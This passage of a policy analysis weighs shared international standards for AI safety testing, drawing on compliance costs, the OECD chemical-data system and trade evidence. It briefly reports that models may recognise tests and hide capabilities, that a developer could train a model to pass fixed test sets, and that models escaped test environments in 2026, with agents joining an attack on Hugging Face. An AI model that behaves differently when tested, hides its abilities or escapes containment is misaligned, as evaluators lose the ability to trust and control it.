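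Cybersecurity offers the closest evidence from another digital field because companies there have dealt with overlapping national rules for years. The OECD's *Towards international coherence of cybersecurity regulations*, published in 2026, compiles surveys, official reviews and cost estimates. Many of its figures concern NIS2, an EU network security directive expected to affect more than 160,000 businesses in Europe. Full compliance would cost a medium-sized company an estimated €200,000 to €500,000. The projected cost for all companies in the EU is €31.2 billion a year.

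These estimates cover the total cost of NIS2, not just the extra cost to companies of differing national rules. Much of the money pays for better security, which is the directive's purpose, and companies would still have to spend it if every country in the world adopted NIS2 word for word. Citing the €31.2 billion as the cost of fragmentation therefore overstates that cost.

Most of the evidence on duplication comes from the companies affected. When the White House asked for comments on cybersecurity rules in 2023, a council that represents the financial industry said some security chiefs spent 30–50% of their time on regulatory compliance, according to Socket, a security company. That figure includes work on rules that don't duplicate others. Many companies also said that complying with several sets of rules for the same risk had left them with less to spend on security. The American reviews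 that the OECD cites dealt mainly with overlaps between federal and state rules, so they provide less evidence about differences between countries.

The OECD acknowledges that no study has directly measured how fragmented cybersecurity rules affect innovation, and it proposes to improve the evidence on costs. Its findings support the idea that companies fill in overlapping reports and repeat similar assessments, but they don't provide a value for r that could be applied to AI.

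The remedies the OECD describes would reduce different parts of compliance costs. The European Commission has proposed a single place to report cybersecurity incidents, which would lower L. It has also proposed that a security certificate from one EU country be valid in all the others, which would lower r. A single reporting point could also help AI developers, because each AI law sets its own deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer can work to the shortest deadline everywhere, but it must still decide whether each law covers the incident and file separate reports.

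### Who bears the duplicate costs

For the largest developers, delaying a release may cost more than testing the model. If a new model would increase a company's revenue by 10%, a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which most duties under SB 53 and RAISE begin, would lose about $137,000 in sales for each day of delay. The EU's Code recommends giving outside evaluators twenty business days of access. If the company could do nothing else to prepare for release during those four weeks, it would lose about $3.8 million, more than double The Future Society's entire estimate for the larger model. Companies with higher revenue would lose more.

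Delay does not fit the formula, because it depends on whether the reviews overlap. If three governments each need four weeks and work at the same time, the developer waits four weeks and loses $3.8 million. If they work one after another, the developer waits twelve weeks and loses about $11.5 million. Governments could avoid the extra eight weeks by scheduling their reviews at the same time, without agreeing on any common tests.

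Simultaneous reviews put more pressure on specialists. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and a developer can't train more of them in the month before a release. For specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses, The Future Society assumed a salary of about €425,000, the highest it found in a job advertisement. If three sets of evaluators want the same people to explain the same model, the developer also loses the work those specialists would have done on safeguards.

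Fixed costs burden small developers most. The Future Society estimates that documentation costs €360,000 for either model, which is 0.02% of the investment in the larger model and 0.59% of the investment in the smaller. Total compliance costs take up about nineteen times as large a share of the smaller model's budget as of the larger's. However, the laws on advanced models exempt most small companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes this for the two American laws. Common standards for testing advanced models would therefore do little for the start-ups that advocates of harmonisation often mention.

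The EU's rules for high-risk systems affect many more companies, including small ones that build recruitment or medical software on someone else's model. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that such companies often lack the legal expertise to interpret the Act, which has created a market for online tools that tell them which rules apply. In a European survey that the OECD cites, 34% of small and medium-sized companies said they would lack the extra resources to comply with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. For these companies, simpler forms and clear advice may matter more than recognition of foreign test results.

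Legal uncertainty can also be expensive for a large company. Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, according to the same study of compliance checkers. Estimates of testing or legal fees would not include the sales Meta gave up. Mutual recognition would not necessarily have helped, since a company that doesn't know what a rule requires can't tell which foreign test would satisfy it.

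Duplicate testing costs some evaluators money and brings in revenue for others. A nonprofit or national institute that pays for its own tests bears the cost of repeating them, and Hugging Face says that money now limits institutes and universities more than technical ability does. But a commercial evaluator earns a second fee when a second government refuses to accept the first result. Some of the testers whose expertise governments need to write common standards would therefore lose business if those standards made repeat tests unnecessary.

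## What shared testing rules have saved in other industries

Nobody has measured how much testing AI developers repeat because one government won't accept another's results. The best estimate from another industry comes from chemicals. OECD countries agreed in 1981 to accept each other's chemical safety tests, and in 2019 the OECD put the net saving from its chemical safety work at more than €300 million a year. Most of that figure depends on a guess about how many tests companies would otherwise repeat.

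### How countries accept each other's chemical tests

Before selling a new pesticide, a company has to find out how poisonous it is, how it breaks down in soil and water, and how much of it remains in food. The tests cost millions of euros, and some use live animals. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, a company that sells in several countries can run them once. The system has four parts:

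- Test guidelines describe how to carry out each test.
- The principles of good laboratory practice set quality standards for how a laboratory organises its work, performs studies and reports them.
- Each country inspects its laboratories and audits their studies. The OECD evaluates the national inspection programmes on site, as *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes.
- Participating countries must accept each other's data if the laboratory followed the guidelines and principles.

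The last part is a legal duty, because a Council decision binds every member that does not abstain, according to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*. A second act in 1989 told members to set up inspections and limited the duty of acceptance to data from countries that did so, according to the Government of Canada. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* says that no country has to accept data from another whose inspection programme has not passed the OECD's evaluation.

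The duty is only to accept the data. The OECD sums up the principle as "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere", and each country still interprets the results and decides what to do. One government can ban a pesticide while another allows it based on the same study. In the break-in example, country B would have to accept A's score of 33% but could still require action at 30%.

APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* lists seven countries outside the OECD that have joined in full: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. Every country in the Network except Kenya therefore already accepts foreign safety tests for chemicals.

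### The OECD's calculation

In *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), the OECD compared what companies spend on testing with what they would spend without shared testing rules. Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the saving.

| Input | Value | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| New pesticides a year | 11 | Governments |
| Cost of testing one pesticide | €21.5 million | Industry |
| Regions where companies sell each pesticide | 3.5 | Industry |
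| Repeat share without the system | 35% | Industry |

With the system, companies test each pesticide once:

11 × €21.5 million = €236.5 million

Without it, they would also repeat 35% of the testing in each of the other 2.5 regions:

€236.5 million × (1 + 2.5 × 0.35) = €443.4 million

The difference is €206.9 million a year, calculated with the general cost formula by leaving out local costs and reducing the repeat share from 35% to zero.

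Three of the four inputs came from a 2018 survey of companies that benefit from the system. These companies can look up what a test costs, but they can only guess how much data regulators would reject without the system. The OECD considers a 35% rejection rate conservative, because it means regulators would still accept 65% of data produced by unfamiliar methods. But the rate could be too high, since the largest markets might have agreed on common tests without the OECD. The calculation also assumes that a company registering a pesticide in one region does so in all the others.

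If the true repeat share were half as large, 17.5%, the saving on pesticides would also halve, to €103.5 million. The table gives the OECD's figures for the whole programme, which also covers industrial chemicals and biocides such as disinfectants.

| Source of saving or cost | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Pesticide tests not repeated | 206.9 |
| Biocide tests not repeated | 61.3 |
| Less testing of new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
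| Less testing of existing industrial chemicals | 0.8 |
| Governments' use of each other's pesticide reviews | 2.2 |
| Common format for pesticide applications | 2.0 |
| Running costs | −8.4 |
| Net saving | 309.5 |

Halving the repeat share for every kind of chemical would cut the net saving to about €156 million, but the system would still easily cover its running costs. On pesticides alone, it would break even with a repeat share of 1.4%. The exact saving is uncertain, but the conclusion that the system pays for itself depends little on the companies' guess.

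However, the €8.4 million covers only the OECD's staff and overheads and the time and travel of delegates to its meetings. It excludes what countries spend inspecting laboratories and what laboratories spend meeting the quality rules. The savings estimate is also incomplete, because the OECD did not estimate what drug companies save. On a more recent page, *Chemical safety and biosafety*, the OECD says the system saves around €410 million a year.

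Savings can grow without companies spending less. The OECD's estimate of the saving on pesticides rose by a third between its 2010 and 2019 reports, partly because regulators had begun to ask for more data. Each set of tests became more expensive, so avoiding a repeat saved more.

The common application format saves much less than the shared tests. It cuts the cost of a second application from 60% to 30% of the cost of the first, but a first application costs only €236,500, about 1% of the cost of testing. A common format could matter more for AI, because The Future Society estimates that documentation and quality management for a large model cost about a third as much as evaluations.

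### What happened to trade

Economists have used trade figures to look for the effects of shared rules, on the theory that companies export more when it costs less to satisfy foreign regulators. Chen and Mattoo (2004), in *Regionalism in Standards*, studied trade in manufactured goods between 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. They recorded which industries each European harmonisation directive covered and which had agreements to recognise foreign product checks.

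On average, each directive raised trade between the participating countries by 32%. It also raised exports to them from rich non-participating countries by 34%, but cut exports from developing ones by 16%. Chen and Mattoo argue that a common rule lets every exporter serve a larger market with one version of a product, but is often stricter than some of the rules it replaces. They suggest firms in developing countries gain less from the larger market and find it harder to meet the stricter rule.

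The effects of mutual recognition depended on whose products qualified. When products from any country qualified, trade between the partners rose by 89%, and countries outside the agreement also exported more, with developing countries gaining most. When only products made in the partner countries qualified, exports from rich countries outside the agreement fell by 28% and those from developing countries by 39%.

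The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. When Chen and Mattoo controlled for other changes in each pair of countries' relationship, their estimate for open recognition agreements fell from 89% to 38%, while their estimate for a directive rose from 32% to 58%. They also studied only five open agreements, including the EU-US agreement of 1998, much of which never worked.

*Harmonization and mutual recognition*, a preliminary draft by Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha (2012), compares the effects of common rules and mutual recognition on trade. It uses data on 68 manufacturing industries from 1995 to 2008 and a database of the product-rule provisions in 72 regional trade agreements. The table shows how much each of the four kinds of provision changed imports when all four were estimated together, with percentages converted from the paper's coefficients.

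| Provision in the trade agreement | Change in imports |
|---|---|
| Recognising each other's conformity assessment | +166% |
| Common product standards | +64% |
| Recognising each other's product standards | +51% |
| Common procedures for conformity assessment | −40% |

A company whose product meets a common standard still has to pay for a second test if the importing country doesn't accept the first. Recognising the exporting country's conformity assessment removes the second test, but requiring both countries to use the same procedure does not. Common procedures might therefore do little for trade, but this doesn't explain why they would reduce it. Orefice and colleagues suggest that countries grant each other less recognition in practice when their agreement also requires common procedures.

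As a check, they tested whether the provisions had a larger effect in industries where technical rules cause more complaints at the World Trade Organization. Recognition of conformity assessment again had the strongest effect. But when all four provisions were included together, the effect of common standards turned negative and that of common procedures turned positive. Only the effects of the two kinds of recognition kept the same sign in both tests.

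Correia de Brito and colleagues doubt that countries save much by recognising each other's tests. They cite estimates that regulatory barriers add 21.5% to the cost of American goods exported to the EU and 25.4% to the cost of European goods exported to the United States. They think duplicate testing accounts for no more than a few percentage points of this. Barriers added about 20% to the cost of telecoms equipment even though the EU and the United States recognised each other's testers. But these estimates leave out the cost of delay, which can be large.

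Exporters complain mainly about procedure. ECIPE's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* describes a survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, who reported over 2,300 problems with product certification. In more than 90% of cases, the problem was at least partly the procedures, rather than solely the company's ability to meet the foreign standard. But a survey of exporters misses companies that gave up on a market because they could not meet its rules.

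Small savings can produce large increases in trade. Guinea and Sharma's *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* cites research suggesting that recognising conformity assessment would lower trade costs by 2–6%. In their economic model, a 2% cut in these costs for machinery and electrical equipment would increase exports between the EU and the United States by $24.8 billion, or about 13% of the $192 billion traded in 2022. This is a projection, and Guinea and Sharma were arguing for a recognition agreement. But it shows why a trade increase of 89% or 166% does not mean that compliance costs fell by nearly as much.

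### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The EU and the United States tried to recognise each other's testers without changing their own product rules, through an *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* that covered six sectors. Business leaders on both sides lobbied for the agreement, and some predicted savings of more than $1.5 billion. Correia de Brito and colleagues traced the agreement's results up to 2016.

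| Sector | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Worked from December 2000 | Growing use of international standards |
| Electromagnetic interference | Worked from December 2000 | Relatively light obligations |
| Recreational boats | Worked from June 2000 to 2006 | The EU added rules on noise and emissions that the agreement did not cover |
| Electrical safety | Never worked | The American regulator insisted on inspecting European testers itself |
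| Medical devices | Defunct by 2003 | The two sides regulated risk differently |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Not working by 2016 | The American regulator wanted to assess each EU country's system |

The sectors that worked in 2016 covered only about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had expected to include.

The electrical safety part of the agreement between the United States and the EU failed because the negotiators had promised something the regulator was unwilling to do. The agreement said that OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, would rely on European authorities to inspect European testers. OSHA insisted on making its own visits, began charging for the process, and rejected some applications because they were incomplete or not in English. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* accused the United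 States of failing to meet its obligations and suspended the EU's side of the deal. The EU later asked OSHA to let manufacturers declare their own products safe, as they could in Europe, but OSHA refused, according to ISHN's *OSHA turns down EU's request for same system* (2010).

The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, was also reluctant to rely on European checks. It wanted to examine each EU country's laws and practices and have their officials take part in joint training and inspections, and it complained that it had too little money for the extra work. The two sides replaced the agreement's section on medicines in 2017, and the FDA has since recognised European inspections of medicine factories. This recognition came about two decades after the original agreement and covers only factory inspections.

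A separate 2004 agreement on marine equipment was much easier to conclude because both sides already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization. It covered 49 types of equipment. That year, the European Commission decided not to pursue any more agreements that left the underlying rules unaligned.

AI is most like telecoms in that new products come out quickly and delay is expensive. In telecoms, this gave both sides a reason to make recognition work. The boats agreement is more worrying for AI, because it stopped working when one side changed its rules, and AI laws are changing much faster than boat rules did. The history of electrical safety suggests that the AI Office would have to take part in any negotiations itself. A trade deal or a statement by the Network can't make the Office trust a foreign evaluation.

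### How far the comparison with AI holds

A pesticide stays the same substance after approval, but a developer can update an AI model's weights, safeguards or tools at any time, and the earlier test result may no longer apply. A recognition agreement for AI would therefore have to specify which version a result covers, which changes require a new test and when the result expires. The outside tests that the EU's Code of Practice recommends every six months are a starting point.

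AI benchmarks and token limits can also be out of date within a year, whereas a toxicity test that worked on last year's pesticide will usually work on this year's. Chemical tests do change, and the OECD announced 56 updates to its guidelines in June 2025 (Slankster-Schmierer, 2025, *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates*). An AI model, unlike a pesticide, may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

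An AI version of the system should therefore rely less on fixed tests and more on inspecting the evaluators. Good laboratory practice covers how a laboratory plans, performs and reports a study, most of which stays the same when the test changes. Inspectors could check that an AI evaluator records the model version, keeps full logs, reads transcripts and repairs broken tasks. An audit that compared the model's answers with their scores might have caught the fault that lowered Singapore's first maths result in the Network's pilot.

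Inspections would not make two evaluators equally good at eliciting a model's capabilities. A chemical laboratory that follows the guideline has done what the regulator needs, but an AI evaluator can follow a protocol perfectly and still miss what a model can do with better prompts. A government that accepts a foreign AI result should therefore keep the right to run further tests if it suspects the score is too low. This would weaken the promise of "tested once", but the developer would still avoid repeating tests that nobody had questioned.

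Shared rules for AI testing would probably save much less than those for chemicals, because there are few advanced models and testing them costs less. Suppose developers released twenty large models a year in three jurisdictions, and each model cost €1.05 million to evaluate, as The Future Society estimated in 2023. With the pesticide industry's repeat share of 35%, accepting foreign results would save about €15 million a year, less than the €18.8 million that the OECD's method gives for a single pesticide. If the repeat share were half as large, the saving would be about €7 million, less than the running costs of the chemicals programme.

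The saving could be larger today because The Future Society's figure leaves out the rising cost of computing. Recognition could save more by shortening delays than by avoiding tests, since a four-week wait can cost a large developer several times as much as the evaluations do.

The most useful feature of the chemical system is that governments share data without having to agree on what is safe, and an AI agreement could also copy that. The United States is unlikely to accept foreign thresholds, but it could apply its own to a British test report. Chen and Mattoo's results suggest that such an agreement should cover any model that an approved evaluator has tested, wherever its developer is based. If it covered only developers in member countries, a company elsewhere would have to pay for repeat tests that its competitors avoided, even if its model was just as safe.

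## Whether lower costs lead to more compliance and more safety

Savings like those in the chemical industry make AI safer only if developers respond to lower costs by following the rules more closely, and if following the rules makes their models less dangerous. The full argument for shared standards has four premises:

1. Differing national rules cause costs that developers could otherwise avoid.
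2. Shared standards remove those costs.
3. Cost is a main reason why developers fall short of the rules.
4. A model that meets the shared standard is at least as safe as one that meets the rules it replaces.

The premises about cost are plausible, although the size of the saving is uncertain. The premises about developers' motives and about safety are much weaker.

### Three accounts of compliance

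The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people break a rule when they gain more from breaking it than they expect to lose. The expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. A developer that skips a test saves its cost, so cheaper tests should increase compliance. But on this account, governments could get the same result by raising fines or catching more offenders.

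Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, a study of why states keep to treaties, doubt that most breaches come from this kind of calculation. Officials have little time, so they follow an established rule by default until something makes them reconsider. States usually fall short because of unclear wording, too little capacity to do what they promised, or social and economic changes they could not control. The remedies are to settle disputes over meaning, offer technical and financial help, and make everyone's conduct more visible. Chayes and Chayes treat states' general tendency to comply as a useful assumption and say nobody could prove it.

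In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that high compliance may only show that the rules require little. They imagine a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%. A school board member hears few mistakes at the concerts and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States can likewise sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

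More demanding agreements need stronger enforcement, because countries gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each country knows that cheating will bring two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Both studies are about countries, while AI developers are companies that a regulator can fine. But the point that compliance can be high because rules require little applies directly to AI law. CSIS found that the US state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while the most demanding ones failed. If every large developer complied with California's SB 53, that would be little evidence of whether they would comply with a stricter law.

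### When a lower cost changes a developer's decision

Suppose a developer has tested its model for another country and is deciding whether to meet the EU's rules as well. As in the earlier example, a full set of tests costs €1 million and local work costs €0.2 million. Complying with the EU's rules would cost €0.7 million if the EU makes the developer repeat half the tests, and €0.2 million if it accepts the existing results.

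Suppose, as before, that the new model would raise the developer's revenue by 10%. Suppose also that the developer sees a 3% chance that the AI Office will catch it and impose the highest fine, which is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The table compares two sizes of developer, with and without a four-week wait for outside evaluators.

| Developer | Cost if it must repeat tests | Cost if the EU accepts earlier tests | Expected fine | Effect of the lower cost |
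|---|---|---|---|---|
| €500 million turnover, no delay | €0.7 million | €0.2 million | €0.45 million | It starts to comply |
| €500 million turnover, four-week delay | €4.5 million | €4.0 million | €0.45 million | None; it still breaks the rule |
| €20 billion turnover, no delay | €0.7 million | €0.2 million | €18 million | None; it complies either way |
| €20 billion turnover, four-week delay | €154.1 million | €153.6 million | €18 million | None; it still breaks the rule |

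The saving changes whether a developer complies only if it brings the cost of compliance from above the expected fine to below it. This rarely happens for a large developer, because the fine and the cost of delay both grow with turnover while the cost of a test does not. With a four-week wait, the larger developer would comply only if it put the chance of the highest fine above about 26%, whether or not it had to repeat any tests. For the smaller developer, having its earlier tests accepted would lower that threshold from 30% to 27%.

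A real developer would also consider the risk of damaging its reputation or losing the European market. These risks make compliance more attractive than it appears in the table, but they also make a saving of €0.5 million matter even less.

Nobody knows the chance of a fine, because the AI Office has so far only requested information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted that the Commission had learned of some AI incidents from the press. ECO quoted her as saying that companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

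To improve its chances of detecting breaches, the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, campaigners complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to go further by building the capacity to check those declarations.

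Shared standards could increase compliance even without lowering its cost. If developers reported their tests in the same format everywhere, regulators could compare the reports and notice what was missing. If this raised the chance of a fine from 3% to 5%, the smaller developer's expected fine would rise to €0.75 million. Without a delay, it would then comply even if it had to repeat half its tests.

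### Who signed the EU's Code

Developers had a financial reason to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less administrative work than companies face if they prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Most leading Western developers signed, as Becker's account predicts.

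The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, but that number overstates support for safety testing. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, and most of the 21 do not appear to make any. The list does not include leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The two best-known American companies that did not sign the full Code do not seem to have been avoiding the cost of tests. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the testing duties. Outlook Business reported that xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Since companies outside the Code can expect more scrutiny, Meta probably chose the more expensive way to comply.

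Common standards might have resolved Meta's complaint about uncertainty if they were clearer than the Code, but they would not have resolved its complaint that the Code required too much.

### Late, thin and changing safety reports

Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit promised to publish a policy on how they would test for severe risks and respond to them. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later, but only twelve had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The commitments were the same in every country, so conflicting national rules cannot explain why the other eight had not. Some of them may not have had a model advanced enough to make a policy urgent, but they also faced no penalty for missing the commitments' deadline.

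*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published policies against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, ranging from 8% to 34% with a median of 18%. They cover only written promises, and a company may do more than it writes down. The assessors work for SaferAI, which also helped write one of the twelve policies, G42's.

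Many of the missing measures would have cost little. The gap between the typical company and the best practice in the industry was widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. A company can appoint a risk officer once, without running tests or waiting for governments to reach an agreement.

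Developers also tend to weaken their commitments over time. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks. About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% at all. Developers were more open about improvements, and failed to clearly identify 52% of them, compared with 70% of the weakenings. An AI system did most of the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

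Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's deep research tool were both available well before the companies published reports on their safety tests, according to SaferAI founder Siméon Campos in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025). Campos did not know whether Google had run its tests late or had only taken a long time to review the report. Neither explanation suggests that Google could not afford the tests.

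Campos also noted that Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, so that the standard no longer covered theft by insiders. Anthropic said it had reconsidered the risk. Campos suspected that the company had also found the original standard too hard to meet in time. If so, the change resulted partly from limited capacity, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and partly from the company's unwillingness to delay the release.

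Commissioner Virkkunen saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough, according to the news agency AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Cheaper tests would not relieve this pressure unless they were also faster.

Smaller developers have a different problem. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined the descriptions that developers attach to models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Of 1,394 English descriptions that mentioned the AI Act, 1,128 mostly stated who was responsible for complying, not how anyone had complied. Mondaq reported that the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined its informal talks on compliance. A summary costs little to write, but publishing one could expose a company to copyright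 claims. Templates and advice might help companies that do not know what to write, but would not persuade those withholding a summary to avoid such claims.

One estimate of the work involved also suggests that cost is a minor obstacle for large developers. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, judged that a big company already taking reasonable precautions would need at most one extra programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply with almost all of the draft's rules for advanced models. He was more worried that pointless paperwork would give safety a bad name inside companies. He recommended letting developers reuse the safety reports they already publish, which is one of the simplest things a common reporting standard could achieve.

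The record suggests that large developers fall short mainly because they want to release models quickly and keep their freedom to decide, and because they have faced few consequences for breaking promises. Repeated testing is a smaller reason. Shared standards could still increase compliance by making duties clearer and breaches easier to see, but the savings alone would probably not increase it much.

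### Weak rules and industry influence

Full compliance does little good if the rule is too weak. Chayes and Chayes mention that the members of the International Whaling Convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the EU's Code before their models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. ECO reported that, in OpenAI's case, more than 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The Commission has not decided whether either company broke the rules.

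An international standard could be weaker than the national rules it replaces, because a country that wants weaker rules can refuse to sign until the others agree to them. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six American state bills, the EU's Code and the Seoul commitments. It found only four duties in all nine: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the later state bills included this requirement. A standard limited to the four shared duties would require neither a shutdown capability nor outside testing.

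Negotiators could instead combine the strongest existing practices. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Developers will sign something more demanding than their usual practice, as they did with the Code, whose safety chapter CSET judged to go "far beyond current industry practices". But the Code is backed by a binding law, unlike the Seoul commitments. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, and it suggests that a purely voluntary world standard would be weaker than the Code.

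Developers may also shape the standard to suit themselves. They know more about their models than any government does, and standards bodies depend on developers' staff for advice. The lightest of the nine frameworks CSIS compared were the Seoul commitments, which governments probably negotiated with the companies, and a proposal from Anthropic. If countries adopt a single international standard, a company could weaken the rules in all of them by winning one argument.

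But lobbyists can also influence rules that are kept separate. New York and California each dropped mandatory outside testing from their bills without any international negotiation. Excluding developers would produce worse tests, because outsiders often don't know how a model works or what it can do. The Code's drafters held more than ten workshops with developers, according to Campos, but independent experts wrote the text. Brundage thought the early drafts were improving in response to criticism from all sides. A process like that lets other experts see what the developers asked for and argue against it, though it cannot remove the developers' advantage.

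### Standards set too early and tests that everyone knows

Evaluators are still learning how to test AI models, so a standard could lock in a bad method. If a treaty had fixed the token limit from the Network's 2025 exercise, every member would now be underestimating the best models in the same way. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes avoid duplicating work so thoroughly that nobody catches a shared mistake. An institute may also find it harder to change its plans once others have adopted them.

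One answer is to update the rules often. Brundage suggested revising the Code every three months and letting developers follow the previous version for another three. The Code also requires "state-of-the-art" methods without specifying them, so the AI Office can raise its expectations as the science improves. But developers would have to pay for legal advice each time the rules changed, and countries could interpret "state of the art" differently, which would bring back the inconsistency the standard was supposed to remove.

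It is safer to standardise only the parts of testing that change slowly, such as record-keeping, and to leave benchmarks, prompts and computing budgets to guidance.

A fixed test is also easier to cheat. Suppose every country used the same forty practice networks for the break-in test, and a developer trained its model to refuse to attack those forty. The score might fall from 33% to 5%, although the model would still break into 33% of networks it had not seen. This can also happen by accident, because copies of the test can end up in the training data.

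Evaluators can agree on how to build and score the networks while keeping the networks secret and replacing them regularly. They then have to show that each new set is as hard as the old one, because otherwise a change in scores could come from the test rather than the model. Campos argues that the structure of the Code also makes gaming harder. Each specific measure serves a broader duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, so a developer that passed a test by training on it would still have failed in that duty. But the AI Office would have to notice, which is easier if it can run a test that the developer has not seen.

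### One shared test or two different ones

When two countries test a model in different ways, the second test may catch a danger that the first one missed. Suppose a model is dangerous and each test has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the errors are independent, the chance that both tests miss it is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A standard that replaced the two tests with one shared test would raise that chance to 20%, five times as high.

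The figure of 4% is too optimistic, because two tests often fail for the same reason. Both teams may use the same public benchmark or have too little time with the model. The model may also recognise both tests and hide what it can do. What matters is how often the second test misses a danger that the first one has already missed:

| Chance that the second test misses what the first missed | Correlation between the errors | Chance that both miss the danger |
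|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 8% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

If each of two tests misses a danger with probability *m* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both miss it with probability *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). There appears to be no published estimate of *ρ* for AI evaluations, but *ρ* is probably well above zero because the institutes share software, benchmarks and methods.

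A shared test could also be better than either of the tests it replaces. If two institutes pooled their experts and money, they might build one that missed only 10% of dangers. It would beat two separate tests with a correlation of 0.5, which together miss 12%, but would be worse than two independent ones. Extra tests also raise more false alarms. If two independent tests each have a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them will.

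Rerunning a test catches different mistakes from designing a new one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between assessors checking or rerunning a developer's tests to confirm its results and assessors using their own methods to test the same claims. A rerun can reveal a programming error, as it did when the American and British institutes compared their maths scores with Singapore's. But if the questions measure the wrong ability, a rerun will not reveal it, because every team asks the same questions. An agreement that saves money by ending reruns therefore loses less protection than one that ends independent test design, provided that someone still inspects the logs.

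### Moving to the laxest jurisdiction

Thurnherr warns that if national rules stay separate, developers might move to the countries with the weakest safety standards, which could lead governments to compete by lowering theirs. A model trained in a country with lax rules can still cause harm elsewhere, since cyberattacks and engineered viruses can cross borders.

There is little evidence that developers are moving to avoid safety tests, and no leading developer appears to have done so. Moving would achieve little, because the AI Act applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based. CSET also thought it unlikely that developers would train separate models for different jurisdictions, given how much each one costs. The rest of the world may therefore also get the safer model that developers build to meet EU rules.

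Withholding a model is easier than moving a company. Meta has already kept an advanced model out of the EU. Campos described a notice on one Meta download telling users not to deploy the model in the EU, and doubted the AI Office would accept this as compliance. If many developers withheld their models, European governments would face pressure to relax their rules. Developers could also keep their most dangerous models for internal use, since the Act exempts some research. However, the Commission may treat the escapes during testing as failures to assess risk, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

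Governments can weaken one another's rules even if no company leaves. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws. Bertuzzi reported that the American government has also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Such political pressure is better documented than companies moving abroad.

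Mutual recognition without a common standard could make the problem worse. Suppose country B accepts any test from country A, and A's evaluators use basic prompts and a small computing budget. A developer whose model would score 52% in B could have it tested in A, where it scores 33%, and stay below B's threshold of 50%. Developers would have a reason to choose the least thorough evaluator, which would give evaluators a reason to become less thorough. Countries need at least a minimum standard for how evaluators work before they recognise each other's tests.

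### A common minimum with extra national tests

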